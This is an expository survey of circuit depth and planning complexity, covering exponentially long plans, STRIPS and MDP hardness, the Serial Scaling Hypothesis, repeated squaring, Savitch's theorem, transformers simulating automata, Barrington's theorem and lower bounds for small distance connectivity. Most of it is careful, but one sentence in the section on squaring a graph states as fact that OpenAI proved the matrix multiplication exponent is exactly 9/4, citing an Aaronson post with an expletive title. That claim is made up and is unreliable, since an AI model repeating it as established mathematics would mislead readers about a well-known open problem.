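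In some exponentially long plans, each action is still easy to choose. Suppose the facts are the digits of a binary counter, and an action can change a 0 to a 1 only when all the digits to its right are 1s, which it resets to 0. With three digits, the only way from 000 to 111 is to count through every number in between, which takes seven actions. With 40 digits, it takes more than a trillion. But the next action always changes the rightmost 0, and a circuit with unbounded fan-in can find that digit in a few levels without working through the rest of the plan.

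Conversely, some very short plans are hard to find. One example is the NP-complete problem of satisfying a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₇". The task is to choose values for the variables that make every clause true. In the planning version, the agent sets each variable once, then ticks off each clause with an action that requires at least one part of the clause to be true. A formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses takes 1,300 actions. If the agent could do several things at once, it could set all the variables in one stage and tick off all the clauses in a second.

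Finding such a plan is hard because there are 2^300 ways to set the variables. A circuit with a separate part for every setting could test them all at once in a few levels, but it would be far too large to build, so the obstacle is the total amount of work. Liu and colleagues likewise note that for problems beyond P, the exponential amount of work may be a bigger bottleneck than serial depth, and they aim their hypothesis at problems of more moderate difficulty.

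If the input sets a polynomial limit on the length of the plan, STRIPS planning is NP-complete. It is in NP because an algorithm can check a proposed plan by carrying out its actions in order. Without a limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete and provably outside uniform NC. A machine can evaluate any uniform NC circuit family with memory bounded by a fixed power of log n, and the space hierarchy theorem implies that PSPACE-complete problems need more memory than any such bound allows. No one has proved that any P-complete problem is outside uniform NC. But the result for planning doesn't show that depth is the main difficulty, since nobody knows of polynomial-size circuits of any depth that solve the problem.

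A planning problem with few states can also be large if the agent can't see which state it is in. The agent must plan using its beliefs about where it might be, and even a few dozen states allow an enormous number of beliefs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that Markov decision processes with partly observed states are PSPACE-complete. *Complexity of Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* reports that for some very succinct representations, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the optimal policy.

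### Predicting the result of a fixed policy

A succinct environment can be hard to predict even when the agent has no decisions to make. Suppose the input gives the starting values of some variables, the rules for updating them under a fixed policy, and a number of steps k, written in unary. The task is to decide whether a given variable will be 1 after k steps.

This problem can encode any circuit. The encoding has a variable for each input bit and each gate, and the policy computes one gate per step. For (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃, the first step sets g₁ to x₁ OR x₂, and the second sets g₂ to g₁ AND x₃. Predicting the final value of g₂ means evaluating the circuit. A circuit with 1,000 gates gives an environment with more than 2^1000 states, although a single run visits only 1,001 of them. If the input listed every state and its successor, following the run would again be an easy path problem.

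The encoding can be much less direct. Greenlaw and colleagues show that predicting whether a given cell will be alive after T steps of Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, is P-complete. In the proof, streams of small moving patterns called gliders carry bits. A device that fires gliders into an incoming stream acts as a NOT gate. Colliding gliders destroy each other, so the device's gliders get through only where the incoming stream has a gap.

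These results concern prediction. An agent that only carries out the policy above computes one gate per step, and the environment stores the result until the next step, so a shallow circuit used once per step is enough. The agent needs to do the whole computation in advance only if its current choice depends on the outcome, for instance if it must decide now whether to bet on the final value of g₂.

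Liu and colleagues make a related argument about training. Common reinforcement learning methods estimate how much reward a policy will collect. They argue that an accurate estimate requires going through the states in order, because reaching the ith state in fewer than about i steps would need a shortcut that realistic environments are unlikely to allow. This is plausible for succinct environments, although P-completeness doesn't show that the number of circuit levels must grow in proportion to i. The argument fails for an environment with a short list of states and known probabilities, because a circuit can compute the expected reward by combining tables.

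### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

The argument about training is part of a broader claim that Liu and colleagues call the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. It holds that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They propose that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions.

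For decisions, they support the hypothesis with a theorem about approximately optimal behavior. The theorem relies on a result in *Probabilistic Log-Space Reductions and Problems Probabilistically Hard for P* (Kirousis and Spirakis, 1988) about the deepest gate that outputs 1 in a circuit on a given input. Even estimating this gate's depth to within a constant factor is P-complete.

Greenlaw and colleagues sketch the reason. Suppose a circuit of depth 10 feeds into a chain of 100 gates that pass its output along unchanged. If the circuit outputs 1, the deepest gate with value 1 is at depth 110. If it outputs 0, no gate deeper than 10 has value 1. An estimate of this depth that never exceeds the true value and is never less than a tenth of it must be at least 11 in the first case and at most 10 in the second, so the circuit's output can be read from the estimate. The same argument works for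 looser estimates if the chain is longer.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a decision problem. The agent sees a circuit of AND and OR gates, the circuit's input values, and a separate chain of gates that all output 1. It first picks a gate from either the circuit or the chain, and the one it didn't choose from is removed. It may then pick one more gate at each step until time runs out. If every gate it picked outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest one, and otherwise its reward is zero.

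The first choice shows which of the two the agent expects to be more valuable. Suppose a decision rule always earns at least half of the maximum reward, and it prefers the circuit to a chain of 64 gates but prefers a chain of 128 gates to the circuit. The preference for the circuit over 64 gates means that the circuit's deepest 1 is at depth 32 or more, and the preference for 128 gates over the circuit means that it is at depth 256 or less. For a circuit of 1,000 gates, it is enough to try 11 chains, with lengths doubling from 1 to 1,024, and different processors can try them all at once. A fast parallel decision rule would therefore give a fast parallel estimate of the depth.

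Therefore, unless NC equals P, no fast parallel rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum reward, however small, in every environment of this kind. The theorem covers rules that choose actions directly and rules that first estimate the value of each state. It applies only to uniform circuit families, so it does not rule out that a long training process could find a fast rule that no simple algorithm can construct.

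This result goes further than the reduction to Markov decision processes, because it rules out even rough approximations and uses neither chance nor an opponent. But the environment is very artificial. The agent looks at a diagram of a logic circuit, and its reward depends on how deep in the diagram it can find a 1.

The difficulty also doesn't depend on the length of the episode. An agent that knows which gates output 1 can earn the maximum reward with its first action, by picking the deepest of them, so the problem would be just as hard if the episode lasted only one step. It is hard because the input doesn't list the rewards, and the agent has to evaluate a circuit to find them. If the input gave the reward for each gate, the agent would only have to pick the largest. The theorem therefore shows that one decision can require a deep computation, but not that the depth grows with the number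 of steps in the plan.

Liu and colleagues conjecture that inherently serial problems are fairly common in reinforcement learning, partly because other P-complete problems, such as linear programming, are also hard to approximate. They suggest that the theorem may explain an experiment with a simulated humanoid, in which networks with eight layers of 256 neurons did better than networks with four layers of 4,096. The experiment shows that extra width did not make up for having fewer layers on that task. But the theorem concerns worst cases as the environment's description grows, so it can't be used to predict whether eight layers will beat four on a particular task. The deeper networks may instead have been easier to train.

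## Shortening a chain of steps by composing them in parallel

When the input lists every state, a circuit can find a long path in a few rounds by joining short paths into longer ones. The same method shortens many other chains of steps. The circuit works out what each step does to every possible state, then combines the steps with one another, instead of following one state through the whole chain.

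Each step is a function from states to states, and two steps in a row form another such function, called their composition. Composition is associative, so three steps give the same result whether the circuit first combines steps 1 and 2 or steps 2 and 3, as long as it keeps them in order. A circuit can therefore combine k steps in pairs, as it would add k numbers, using a balanced tree of about log₂ k levels.

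### Following pointers

In the table below, each of eight nodes points to one node. The one-step row is the input, and the circuit computes the rows under it.

| Starting node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| After 2 steps | 7 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| After 4 steps | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| After 8 steps | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

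One step from node 1 leads to node 4, and one step from node 4 leads to node 7, so two steps from node 1 lead to node 7. The circuit does this lookup for every node in parallel to fill in the two-step row. It then applies the two-step row twice to get the four-step row (from 1 to 7, then from 7 to 5), and the four-step row twice to get the eight-step row (from 1 to 5, then from 5 to 2), so three rounds replace eight steps. Following the pointers from node 1 one at a time gives 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 and finally 2, the same answer.

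The three rounds take 24 lookups instead of eight because the circuit finds the destination from all eight nodes, not just the starting one. Over longer distances, doubling can save work. For 1,024 steps, it needs ten rounds and 80 lookups instead of 1,024. But this saving depends on every step using the same pointers. If each step had its own pointers, the tree would still have ten levels, but it would need 1,023 compositions of eight lookups each, or 8,184 lookups.

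### Squaring a graph

A planner usually has a choice of actions, so a state can lead to several others and one pointer per state isn't enough. The circuit instead uses a table with an entry x(i, j) for each pair of states, which is 1 if some action leads from state i to state j. It also sets every x(i, i) to 1, which lets the agent wait. Chen, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Near-optimal small-depth lower bounds for small distance connectivity*, give the formula for a path of at most two steps from i to j:

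y(i, j) = (x(i, 1) AND x(1, j)) OR (x(i, 2) AND x(2, j)) OR … OR (x(i, n) AND x(n, j))

Each term tests one possible midpoint. The formula squares a matrix, with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition, so theorists call the method repeated squaring. Applying the formula to its own output covers paths of at most four steps, then eight, and so on. With unbounded fan-in, each squaring takes one level of ANDs and one level of ORs, so the total depth is about 2 log₂ k. With fan-in two, each OR over n midpoints becomes a tree of depth about log₂ n, so the total depth is roughly log₂ k × log₂ n.

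Each squaring uses n³ AND gates. For 1,000 states and 1,024 steps, the circuit has 20 levels and about ten billion gates. *Formulas vs. Circuits for Small Distance Connectivity* (Rossman, 2013) gives an upper bound of order kn³ gates, which is enough even if the graph changes at every step. The size depends on the number of operations needed for matrix multiplication. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

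To choose a first action, the circuit checks whether each available action leads to a state with a path of at most k − 1 steps to the goal. It then returns the first action that passes. This adds only a few levels, and the circuit never has to write out the plan.

Other operations in place of AND and OR solve other problems from the previous section:

| What each entry holds | Joining two halves of a path | Combining the midpoints |
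|---|---|---|
| Whether a path exists | AND | OR |
| The highest total reward | Addition | Maximum |
| The probability of arriving, under a fixed policy | Multiplication | Addition |

Arithmetic takes more levels than AND and OR, but the same number of rounds. None of these rows covers an agent that both faces chance and makes choices.

### Savitch's theorem

Walter Savitch used the same halving in 1970 to save memory instead of time. To decide whether a path of at most k steps leads from s to t, his algorithm tries every state as a midpoint, one after another. For each midpoint, it checks for a path of at most k/2 steps from s to the midpoint, then reuses the same memory to check for one from the midpoint to t. It splits each of those checks the same way until the paths are one step long.

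The algorithm stores only one midpoint for each level of halving. In a graph with a million nodes, that is about 20 midpoints of 20 bits each, or 400 bits plus some bookkeeping. For n nodes, the memory is proportional to (log n)². However, the algorithm recomputes the same short paths repeatedly, and in the worst case it makes about 10^126 checks. Repeated squaring solves each of these subproblems once and stores the result, so the number of gates stays polynomial.

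By Savitch's theorem, an ordinary machine needs only about S² bits of memory to do anything that a machine that can guess does with S bits, provided S is at least log n. This explains why STRIPS planning is in PSPACE even though plans can be exponentially long. With 50 facts, a shortest plan has fewer than 2^50 steps, so 50 levels of halving are enough. The algorithm can decide whether a plan exists using about 2,500 bits for midpoints, but it takes far too long to be practical.

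Rossman described Savitch's memory bound in 2013 as still the best known for paths in directed graphs. A uniform family of polynomial-size circuits whose depth grew more slowly than log k would improve on it. (Circuits can use fewer than log₂ k levels if they may have many more gates.)

### Processes with few states

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads one input symbol per step. The symbol determines which function the automaton applies to its state. In binary addition, for example, the state is the carry, which each column sets to 0, sets to 1 or leaves unchanged. Two neighboring columns together also do one of these three things. The pair has the same effect as the left column, unless the left column leaves the carry unchanged, in which case the pair has the same effect as the right column.

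An adder needs the carry at every column. In 1980, Richard Ladner and Michael Fischer showed how to compute all these partial results together, a method called parallel prefix computation. Their circuits combine k functions in about log₂ k levels of composition, using fewer than 4k compositions. For n-bit addition, this gives at most 14n gates with fan-in two and about 2 log₂ n levels. A 64-bit adder needs at most 896 gates and 14 levels, fewer gates than carry lookahead but more levels.

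The same construction works for every finite automaton. If there are q states, a list of q entries can describe any function from states to states, and a circuit of fixed size can compose two such lists. A circuit with fan-in two can then simulate the whole run in depth proportional to log k, which puts the problem in NC1.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, applied this idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In each layer, every position in the text can read from earlier positions, so the layer can combine the function for one stretch of steps with the function for the stretch before it. It can also follow several hops through a text in the same way. They proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton for T steps with a number of layers proportional to log T and a width that grows at most with the square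 of the number of states.

Some automata need even fewer layers, because a transformer layer can also add up values from many positions at once. One layer can find the parity of a string by counting the 1s and checking whether the count is odd. Two layers are enough to track an agent that moves left or right along a row of cells with a wall at each end, however long the row or the sequence of moves is. Moves into a wall have no effect, so the sum of all the moves can give the wrong position. But every move after the agent's last visit to a wall succeeds, so the network can locate that visit and add up only the moves since then.

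These proofs show that shallow solutions exist. To test whether training finds them, Liu, Ash and colleagues trained small GPT-2-like transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 steps. An automaton with two input symbols has 2^100 possible sequences of that length, and each network was trained on at most a million, so it couldn't memorize the answers. For every finite automaton they tried, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences. More complex automata needed deeper networks, and training was unstable.

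The networks did much worse on sequences unlike those in training. On parity, accuracy fell when 1s were rarer or more common than in training, and when sequences were longer. Accuracy was also lower for counts of 1s that had seldom come up in training, as one would expect if the network counts the 1s but has learned which counts are odd only for familiar ones. A recurrent network, which updates its state one symbol at a time, kept perfect accuracy. So did transformers that learned to write out the intermediate states and to attend mostly to recent ones. The experiment shows that training can find a shallow shortcut when the process has few states and examples are plentiful, but a learned shortcut may be less reliable than the step-by-step method it replaces.

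### Constant depth and permutations of five objects

Counting also works for some processes where, unlike in parity, the order of the steps matters. Consider a train on a circular track with three stations, numbered 0 to 2. The command "drive" moves it one station in the direction it faces, and "turn" reverses its direction. For the commands drive, drive, turn, drive, turn, drive, a circuit can first count the turns before each drive. An even count means the train moves forward, and an odd count means it moves backward. The circuit then adds the moves +1, +1, −1 and +1 to get 2, so a train that starts at station 0 ends at station 2. Two rounds of counting are enough for any number of commands.

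A theorem of Krohn and Rhodes generalizes this example. It breaks an automaton into simpler parts, each of which feeds into the next. For solvable automata, these parts are only counters that wrap around, like the train's position, and memory cells that an input can overwrite. Liu, Ash and colleagues used the theorem to show that transformers can simulate every solvable automaton with a number of layers that doesn't depend on the number of steps. The number of layers does depend on the number of states, and their bound on the width is doubly exponential in the number of states, so their result guarantees a practical shortcut only for very small automata.

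Permutations of five objects don't break down in this way. Suppose there are balls in five numbered positions. Shuffle a moves the ball in position 1 to position 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Shuffle b moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. If we do a, do b, undo a and then undo b, the ball in position 1 ends up in position 3, 3 in 2, 2 in 5, 5 in 4 and 4 in 1. But if we leave out a and its reversal, b and its reversal cancel and every ball returns to its place. The same happens if we leave out b and its reversal.

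This sequence of shuffles works like an AND gate. To compute x AND y, we include a and its reversal only if x is 1, and b and its reversal only if y is 1. The balls move only if both bits are 1. The resulting shuffle is again a cycle through all five positions, so after some relabeling it can replace a or b in a larger AND. A NOT gate needs one extra shuffle. Each level of AND gates makes the sequence about four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of about n² shuffles. The construction fails with three or four balls, because after at most three levels of nesting every ball always returns to its place.

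David Barrington used this construction to prove that following a list of permutations of five objects is NC1-complete (full paper published in 1989). The problem is in NC1 because a tree can compose the permutations, and it is complete because every problem in NC1 can be translated into it. TC0 circuits, which have constant depth, can therefore solve it only if TC0 equals NC1. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu and colleagues) places the same problem in TC1, which allows logarithmic depth with majority gates of any fan-in. That is correct but less precise, since logarithmic depth with two-input gates is enough. The paper also treats the problem as lying outside TC0, which nobody has proved.

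Composing 1,000 shuffles in a tree takes ten levels, each a few gates deep, so the problem needs far fewer levels than steps.

### When there are too many states

Composition takes little computation when there are few states, but m yes-or-no variables give 2^m states, and a table of all transitions between pairs of states has 4^m entries. The table below compares doubling with taking 1,000 steps one at a time.

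| | 10 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Entries in the table of pairs | 1,048,576 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Rounds of doubling | 10 | 10 |
| Variable updates when stepping | 10,000 | 50,000 |

With 10 variables, a circuit can replace 1,000 steps with ten rounds if it has room for a table of about a million entries. With 50 variables, no computer could hold the table, but taking the 1,000 steps one at a time requires only 50,000 updates of single variables. If every state has one successor, a list with one entry per state can replace the table, but for 50 variables the list would take about seven petabytes, and each added variable would more than double its size.

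The table's size depends on the environment, not on the number of steps. A much longer horizon adds only a few rounds in a small environment, but the table for a large environment is impractically large even when the horizon is short.

A circuit that works on both halves of a 1,000-step run at once needs a summary of the second half that covers all 2^50 possible starting states, even though the run visits at most 1,001 states. The rules for one step may fit on a page, but a table for 500 steps would have 2^50 entries, and there may be no shorter summary that is quick to compute. If circuits could always compute and combine short summaries quickly, they could quickly predict the result of a fixed policy in any environment described by variables. That problem is P-complete, so NC would equal P.

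### Steps with short summaries

Many processes with an enormous number of states have short summaries. The simplest are those whose variables don't affect each other. If 50 doors open and close independently, a circuit can keep a separate table of four entries for each door, for a total of 200 entries instead of 4^50.

A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and its parts move together. Each turn permutes the 48 stickers that can move, and so does any sequence of turns. A list of 48 numbers can therefore summarize 1,000 turns, and a circuit can compute that list in ten rounds by composing them in parallel. This makes it easy to predict the result of a given sequence, but it doesn't help find a sequence that solves the cube.

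Linear updates also have short summaries. Suppose each of 50 bits becomes the parity of some set of the old bits. A 50-by-50 matrix describes one step, and multiplying two such matrices gives a matrix of the same size that describes both steps. Squaring the matrix ten times gives the matrix for 1,024 repetitions of the same step.

Liu and colleagues use this property to explain the difference between two kinds of neural network that read text in order. In a state-space model, each input changes the internal state linearly. After many steps, an early input's contribution is that input multiplied by a power of a fixed matrix, so the model can compute all the contributions at once. In a recurrent network, the internal state changes nonlinearly, so they argue that the network can't skip steps. This is true in general, but some nonlinear networks can. If a recurrent network's internal state can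 take only a few values, the network is a finite automaton, and a tree can compose its steps.

Leslie Valiant, Sven Skyum, Stuart Berkowitz and Charles Rackoff proved a more general result for polynomials in 1983. If a sequence of s additions and multiplications computes a polynomial of degree d, then a circuit whose size is polynomial in s and d can compute it in depth proportional to log d × (log s + log d). This holds even if the original sequence is one long chain.

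How much this helps depends on how fast the degree grows. If each step multiplies the running value by a new input, the degree after 1,000 steps is about 1,000, and log₂ d is only about 10. Squaring the running value at each step doubles the degree each time, so after 1,000 steps the degree is 2^1000, log₂ d is 1,000, and the theorem doesn't shorten the chain. The time-lock puzzle of Rivest, Shamir and Wagner is a chain of such squarings. The degree can also double with each level of a circuit of AND gates, because AND becomes multiplication when we write the circuit as a polynomial.

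## How large a circuit of only a few layers must be

Repeated squaring finds a path of k steps in about 2 log₂ k levels. A circuit can use fewer levels if it has more gates, and theorists have proved a lower bound on how many gates it needs for a given number of levels. The problem, called small distance connectivity, is to decide whether a graph with n nodes has a path of at most k steps from a node s to a node t. The circuits in this section use AND, OR and NOT gates with unbounded fan-in. Their input is the whole graph, with one bit for each possible edge.

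Whether the edges have directions makes little difference. Rossman describes how to turn a directed graph into an undirected one by making k + 1 copies of every node, one for each moment of the plan. Each edge from i to j becomes k edges, each joining one moment's copy of i to the next moment's copy of j. For 1,000 nodes and 16 steps, the new graph has 17,000 nodes.

### Covering more steps in each round

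Each round of repeated squaring joins two steps into one by checking every midpoint. A round can also join t steps into one by checking, for each pair of nodes, every sequence of t − 1 nodes in between. One AND gate per sequence checks that all t edges are present, and one OR gate per pair combines the results, so a round takes two levels. There are n² pairs and n^(t−1) sequences for each, so it needs about n^(t+1) AND gates. The output is a new graph, with an edge wherever the old one had a path of at most t steps.

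After d rounds, an edge stands for a path of up to t^d steps, so covering k steps requires t = k^(1/d). The whole circuit has depth 2d, and Chen and colleagues give its size as n^(k^(1/d) + O(1)), where O(1) stands for some constant. The table shows the size for n = 1,000 and k = 16.

| Rounds | Steps joined in each round | Depth | AND gates in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 10^51 |
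| 2 | 4 | 4 | 10^15 |
| 3 | up to 3 | 6 | up to 10^12 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 10^9 |

The circuit with four rounds is ordinary repeated squaring, and its four billion AND gates are fewer than the transistors on a large modern chip. The circuit with one round would need more gates than the Earth has atoms, or about 10^45 if it checked only the pair s and t. A lookup table for the whole input would be far larger, with entries for up to 2^1,000,000 different graphs.

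Halving the number of rounds squares the number of steps that each round must join. For paths of 256 steps, each round therefore needs 10^9 gates if there are eight rounds, but 10^51 if there are two. Going from eight rounds to four makes each round a million times larger, and going from four to two makes it larger by a further factor of 10^36.

A depth-two circuit that takes an OR of ANDs can do no better than enumerate the routes. It needs a separate AND gate for every possible 16-step route from s to t, because the graph might contain that route and no other edges. A circuit with more levels might use a cleverer method than joining short paths into longer ones, so a lower bound has to rule out even methods that don't resemble path-finding.

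### The lower bound

Chen and colleagues proved that any circuit of depth d for this problem has size at least n^(Ω(k^(1/d)/d)), provided k is at most n^(1/5). Here Ω(x) means at least some positive constant times x. For longer paths, up to k = n, they proved a weaker bound with k^(1/(5d)) in place of k^(1/d). Both bounds apply to non-uniform circuits, so they hold however much computation goes into designing the circuit, as long as the graph is part of the input.

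Comparing this with the construction above requires the same depth for both. A circuit of depth d has room for only d/2 rounds, so the construction's exponent is of order k^(2/d). For paths of 10,000 steps and circuits of depth 4, k^(2/d) is 100, while k^(1/d)/d is 2.5. Despite this gap, both exponents grow as a power of k at any fixed depth, so the circuit must become extremely large as paths get longer.

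The bound also limits how shallow a circuit of polynomial size can be. The exponent can't exceed a constant in such a circuit, so k^(1/d) is at most a constant times d. If that constant were 1, a circuit of depth d could handle at most d^d steps, which is 256 at depth 4 and about 17 million at depth 8. In general, the depth must be at least of order log k / log log k. For k = 65,536, this expression equals 4 with base-2 logarithms, while repeated squaring takes depth 32.

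So the depth has to grow with the number of steps, but only roughly logarithmically. For an agent that has a list of every state and whose actions are deterministic, these theorems rule out planning at constant depth and polynomial size as the horizon grows. They don't require anything close to one layer per step, and no theorem could, because repeated squaring needs far fewer layers than that.

### Earlier bounds

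The first lower bounds came from parity. A string of k bits can be turned into a graph with two rows of nodes, labeled even and odd, with one column for the start and one for each bit read. If a bit is 0, the edges to the next column stay in the same row, and if it is 1, they cross to the other row. A path of k steps from the first even node to the last odd node exists exactly when the number of 1s is odd, so a circuit that finds paths can also compute parity. Furst, Saxe and Sipser had already shown that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, so they cannot find paths either.

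This argument gives no useful lower bound on circuit size for short paths. A lookup table for any function of 16 bits, including parity, needs at most 65,536 entries, fewer than the million possible edges of a directed graph with 1,000 nodes. Short paths are hard to find because of the number of nodes they might pass through, and accounting for that required other methods.

Miklós Ajtai proved in 1989 that constant depth and polynomial size are not enough if k grows with n, however slowly. Bellantoni, Pitassi and Urquhart later analysed his argument and showed that the depth must be at least of order log\* k, the number of times one must take the logarithm of k to get down to 1 (4 for k = 65,536). In 1998, Beame, Impagliazzo and Pitassi raised this lower bound to order log log k, for k up to log n.

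Rossman then proved that the depth must be of order log k, which matches repeated squaring, but only for k up to log log n. Paths of 16 steps meet this condition only in graphs with at least 2^65,536 nodes. Chen and colleagues' bound is slightly weaker but covers paths of every length.

Rossman obtained his result by studying formulas, which can't reuse intermediate results. He showed that formulas for this problem need n^(Ω(log k)) gates, even if they are fairly deep. A formula that does repeated squaring for 1,000 nodes and 16 steps reads input bits in 1.6 × 10^13 places.

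### Hard graphs built from formulas

Chen and colleagues build their hard graphs from logical formulas in which each variable appears once. Each variable becomes an edge that is present when the variable is 1. An OR becomes parallel routes, and an AND becomes stages that a path must cross in sequence. For (a OR b) AND (c OR d), the edges a and b both run from s to a middle node, and c and d both run from there to t. A path from s to t exists exactly when the formula is true. In a larger formula where all gates on a level have the same type and fan-in, the number of steps in a path from s to t is the product of the fan-ins of the AND levels.

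Michael Sipser used formulas of this type in 1983 to show that extra depth can save gates. His formulas, now called Sipser functions, alternate levels of AND and OR gates, all with the same fan-in. For example, a formula with three levels of fan-in 10, an AND of ten ORs of ten ANDs, has 1,000 variables and needs only 111 gates. Multiplying it out into an OR of ANDs takes ten billion AND gates.

In 1986 Johan Håstad, improving on work by Sipser and Andrew Yao, proved that no cleverer method avoids this kind of growth. By his depth hierarchy theorem, removing a single level can make the required circuit exponentially larger. For every d, there is a function that a circuit of depth d can compute with a number of gates proportional to n, but that any circuit of depth d − 1 needs at least 2^(n^(Ω(1/d))) gates to compute.

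In a Sipser function, the ANDs have as many inputs as the ORs, so the corresponding graph has long paths for its size. To study short paths in large graphs, Chen and colleagues use a skewed version in which the ANDs have a small fan-in u and the ORs a much larger one, w. With d levels of ANDs, a path has k = u^d steps, so u = k^(1/d). They prove that a circuit of depth d needs at least w^(Ω(u)) gates to compute this formula, which has depth 2d + 1.

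Flattening the formula by hand also produces the number w^u. Multiplying out an AND of u ORs, each with w inputs, gives an OR of w^u ANDs, or 100 million ANDs for u = 4 and w = 100. Doing this at every other level of ANDs and merging neighboring levels of the same type reduces the depth from 2d + 1 to d + 1. The resulting size is n^(O(u/d)), so the lower bound for these formulas is close to the best possible.

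### Removing one layer at a time

Håstad's proof uses a random restriction, which sets most of the variables to random values and leaves the rest unset. A single 0 determines the output of an AND gate, and a single 1 determines the output of an OR gate, so random values determine the output of most gates with many inputs. A short decision tree, which checks a few variables one after another, can then usually compute what remains of the two levels nearest the inputs. Every short decision tree can be written either as an OR of small ANDs or as an AND of small ORs. Choosing the form whose top gate matches the gates above it merges two levels, making the circuit one level shallower.

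Choosing each variable's value independently would ruin the Sipser function too, because nearly all of its lowest gates would become constant. Håstad therefore correlated the random values so that the function loses only one level with each restriction. If a small circuit with one fewer level could compute the function, repeated restrictions would reduce the circuit to a short decision tree while the function still had two levels. No short decision tree can compute what remains, so no such circuit exists.

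These restrictions are too destructive for the skewed formulas. When k is small, the formula is an OR of ANDs, with one AND of k inputs for every possible path, and a single restriction of Håstad's kind would usually collapse it. Chen and colleagues instead use random projections, which can merge variables as well as fix them. *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (Rossman, Servedio and Tan, 2015) had recently used the same technique to extend Håstad's theorem.

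The projection treats each smallest block of the graph, a series of u stages with parallel edges in each, as a unit:

1. With a small probability q, it keeps the block and replaces all of its edges with copies of one new edge. A path then crosses the block in one step instead of u.
2. Otherwise it breaks the block. It picks one stage at random and either removes all the edges in that stage and keeps all the others, or does the reverse. No path can cross the block either way.

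With u = 2 and k = 16, repeated projections shorten the paths from 16 steps to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. The proof sets q so that if w is a million, about 97 of every million parallel blocks remain, which is enough for the smaller graph to have the same structure as the original.

The circuit fares worse, because an AND gate can confirm that a block is passable only if it reads an edge in each of the u stages. A gate with fewer than u inputs misses at least one stage, so the random values in broken blocks can fix its output, as they can for any small gate, and broken blocks are far more common than intact ones. Merging also eliminates any gate that requires one edge of a block to be present and another to be absent, since it can never output 1 once the two are the same edge.

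Each projection removes a level from the circuit. After d projections, a circuit that was too small becomes a decision tree that checks fewer than u edges. But the graph still has at least u parallel edges from s to t, and the tree can't rule out a connection without checking all of them. The circuit therefore gives a wrong answer for some graph.

The lower-bound proof resembles the upper-bound construction in reverse. The construction uses two levels of the circuit to join several steps into one, but the proof removes only one level each time it contracts the path. This is why the exponent contains k^(2/d) in the upper bound and k^(1/d) in the lower bound.

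### Limits of the bound

The theorem doesn't show that the gate counts in the table for 1,000 nodes are necessary. Its stronger form requires k to be at most n^(1/5), which limits paths to three steps in a graph of 1,000 nodes. It covers paths of 16 steps only in graphs with about a million nodes or more.

The constant in the exponent is also small. The last calculation in the proof guarantees an exponent of only about 0.003 × u/d. An earlier line in the proof gives a better figure for short paths, but even that can be too weak to be useful. With u = 4 and d = 2, so that the paths have 16 steps, the lower bound on the number of gates is smaller than the number of edges in the graph, however large the graph is. Any circuit that reads its whole input meets that bound. The theorem describes how the required circuit size grows as paths get longer, and is not suited to estimating the size of a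 particular circuit.

It is also a worst-case result, so a circuit might fail on a few nested graphs but work on most maps. There is some evidence that hardness isn't confined to rare inputs. Rossman's bound for formulas extends to a natural average-case version of the path problem. Rossman and colleagues also proved that a circuit of subexponential size with one level too few agrees with a version of the Sipser function on barely more than half of all inputs. Translated from formulas to graphs, this result applies to a network in which each edge is present with probability 1/2. But those networks are nested in the same artificial way, and neither result covers graphs of roads or of a robot's possible movements.

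The problem doesn't get easier if a planner needs only the first action of a shortest plan. In the hard graphs, s and t are either exactly u^d steps apart or not connected. We can add a new starting node with two edges, one to s and one to a separate chain that reaches t after u^d + 1 more steps. The first step of a shortest route then goes to s exactly when the original graph has a path from s to t, so a circuit that finds this step also solves the original problem.

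If the graph is instead fixed and only the start and goal vary, a table with one entry for each pair of nodes gives the next step in two levels of gates. For 1,000 nodes, the table has only a million entries. For a billion nodes, it would be too large, and it is an open question how much smaller a shallow circuit could be. *Reviving Thorup's Shortcut Conjecture* (2025) considers circuits made only of OR gates, which pass signals along a fixed graph. It conjectures that every such circuit with m wires has an equivalent with about m wires, up to logarithmic factors, whose depth is a power of log m. An earlier argument by Hesse against shortcuts of this kind applies only if the shortcuts add edges but no nodes.

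The bound doesn't cover majority gates either. If most of a majority gate's inputs receive random values, the 0s and 1s often nearly balance, and the few remaining inputs can still determine the output. Random restrictions therefore don't fix the output of these gates the way they do for ANDs and ORs. The usual model of a neural network has majority gates, so the theorem doesn't directly limit neural networks.

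### Why a slightly stronger bound would be a breakthrough

The exponent in the lower bound divides k^(1/d) by d, which makes the bound useless for circuits that are only moderately shallow. For k = 65,536 and d = 8, k^(1/d) is 4, and dividing by 8 leaves 1/2. Chen and colleagues point out that a bound without this division, n^(k^(Ω(1/d))) for every k and d, would prove that path-finding is not in NC1.

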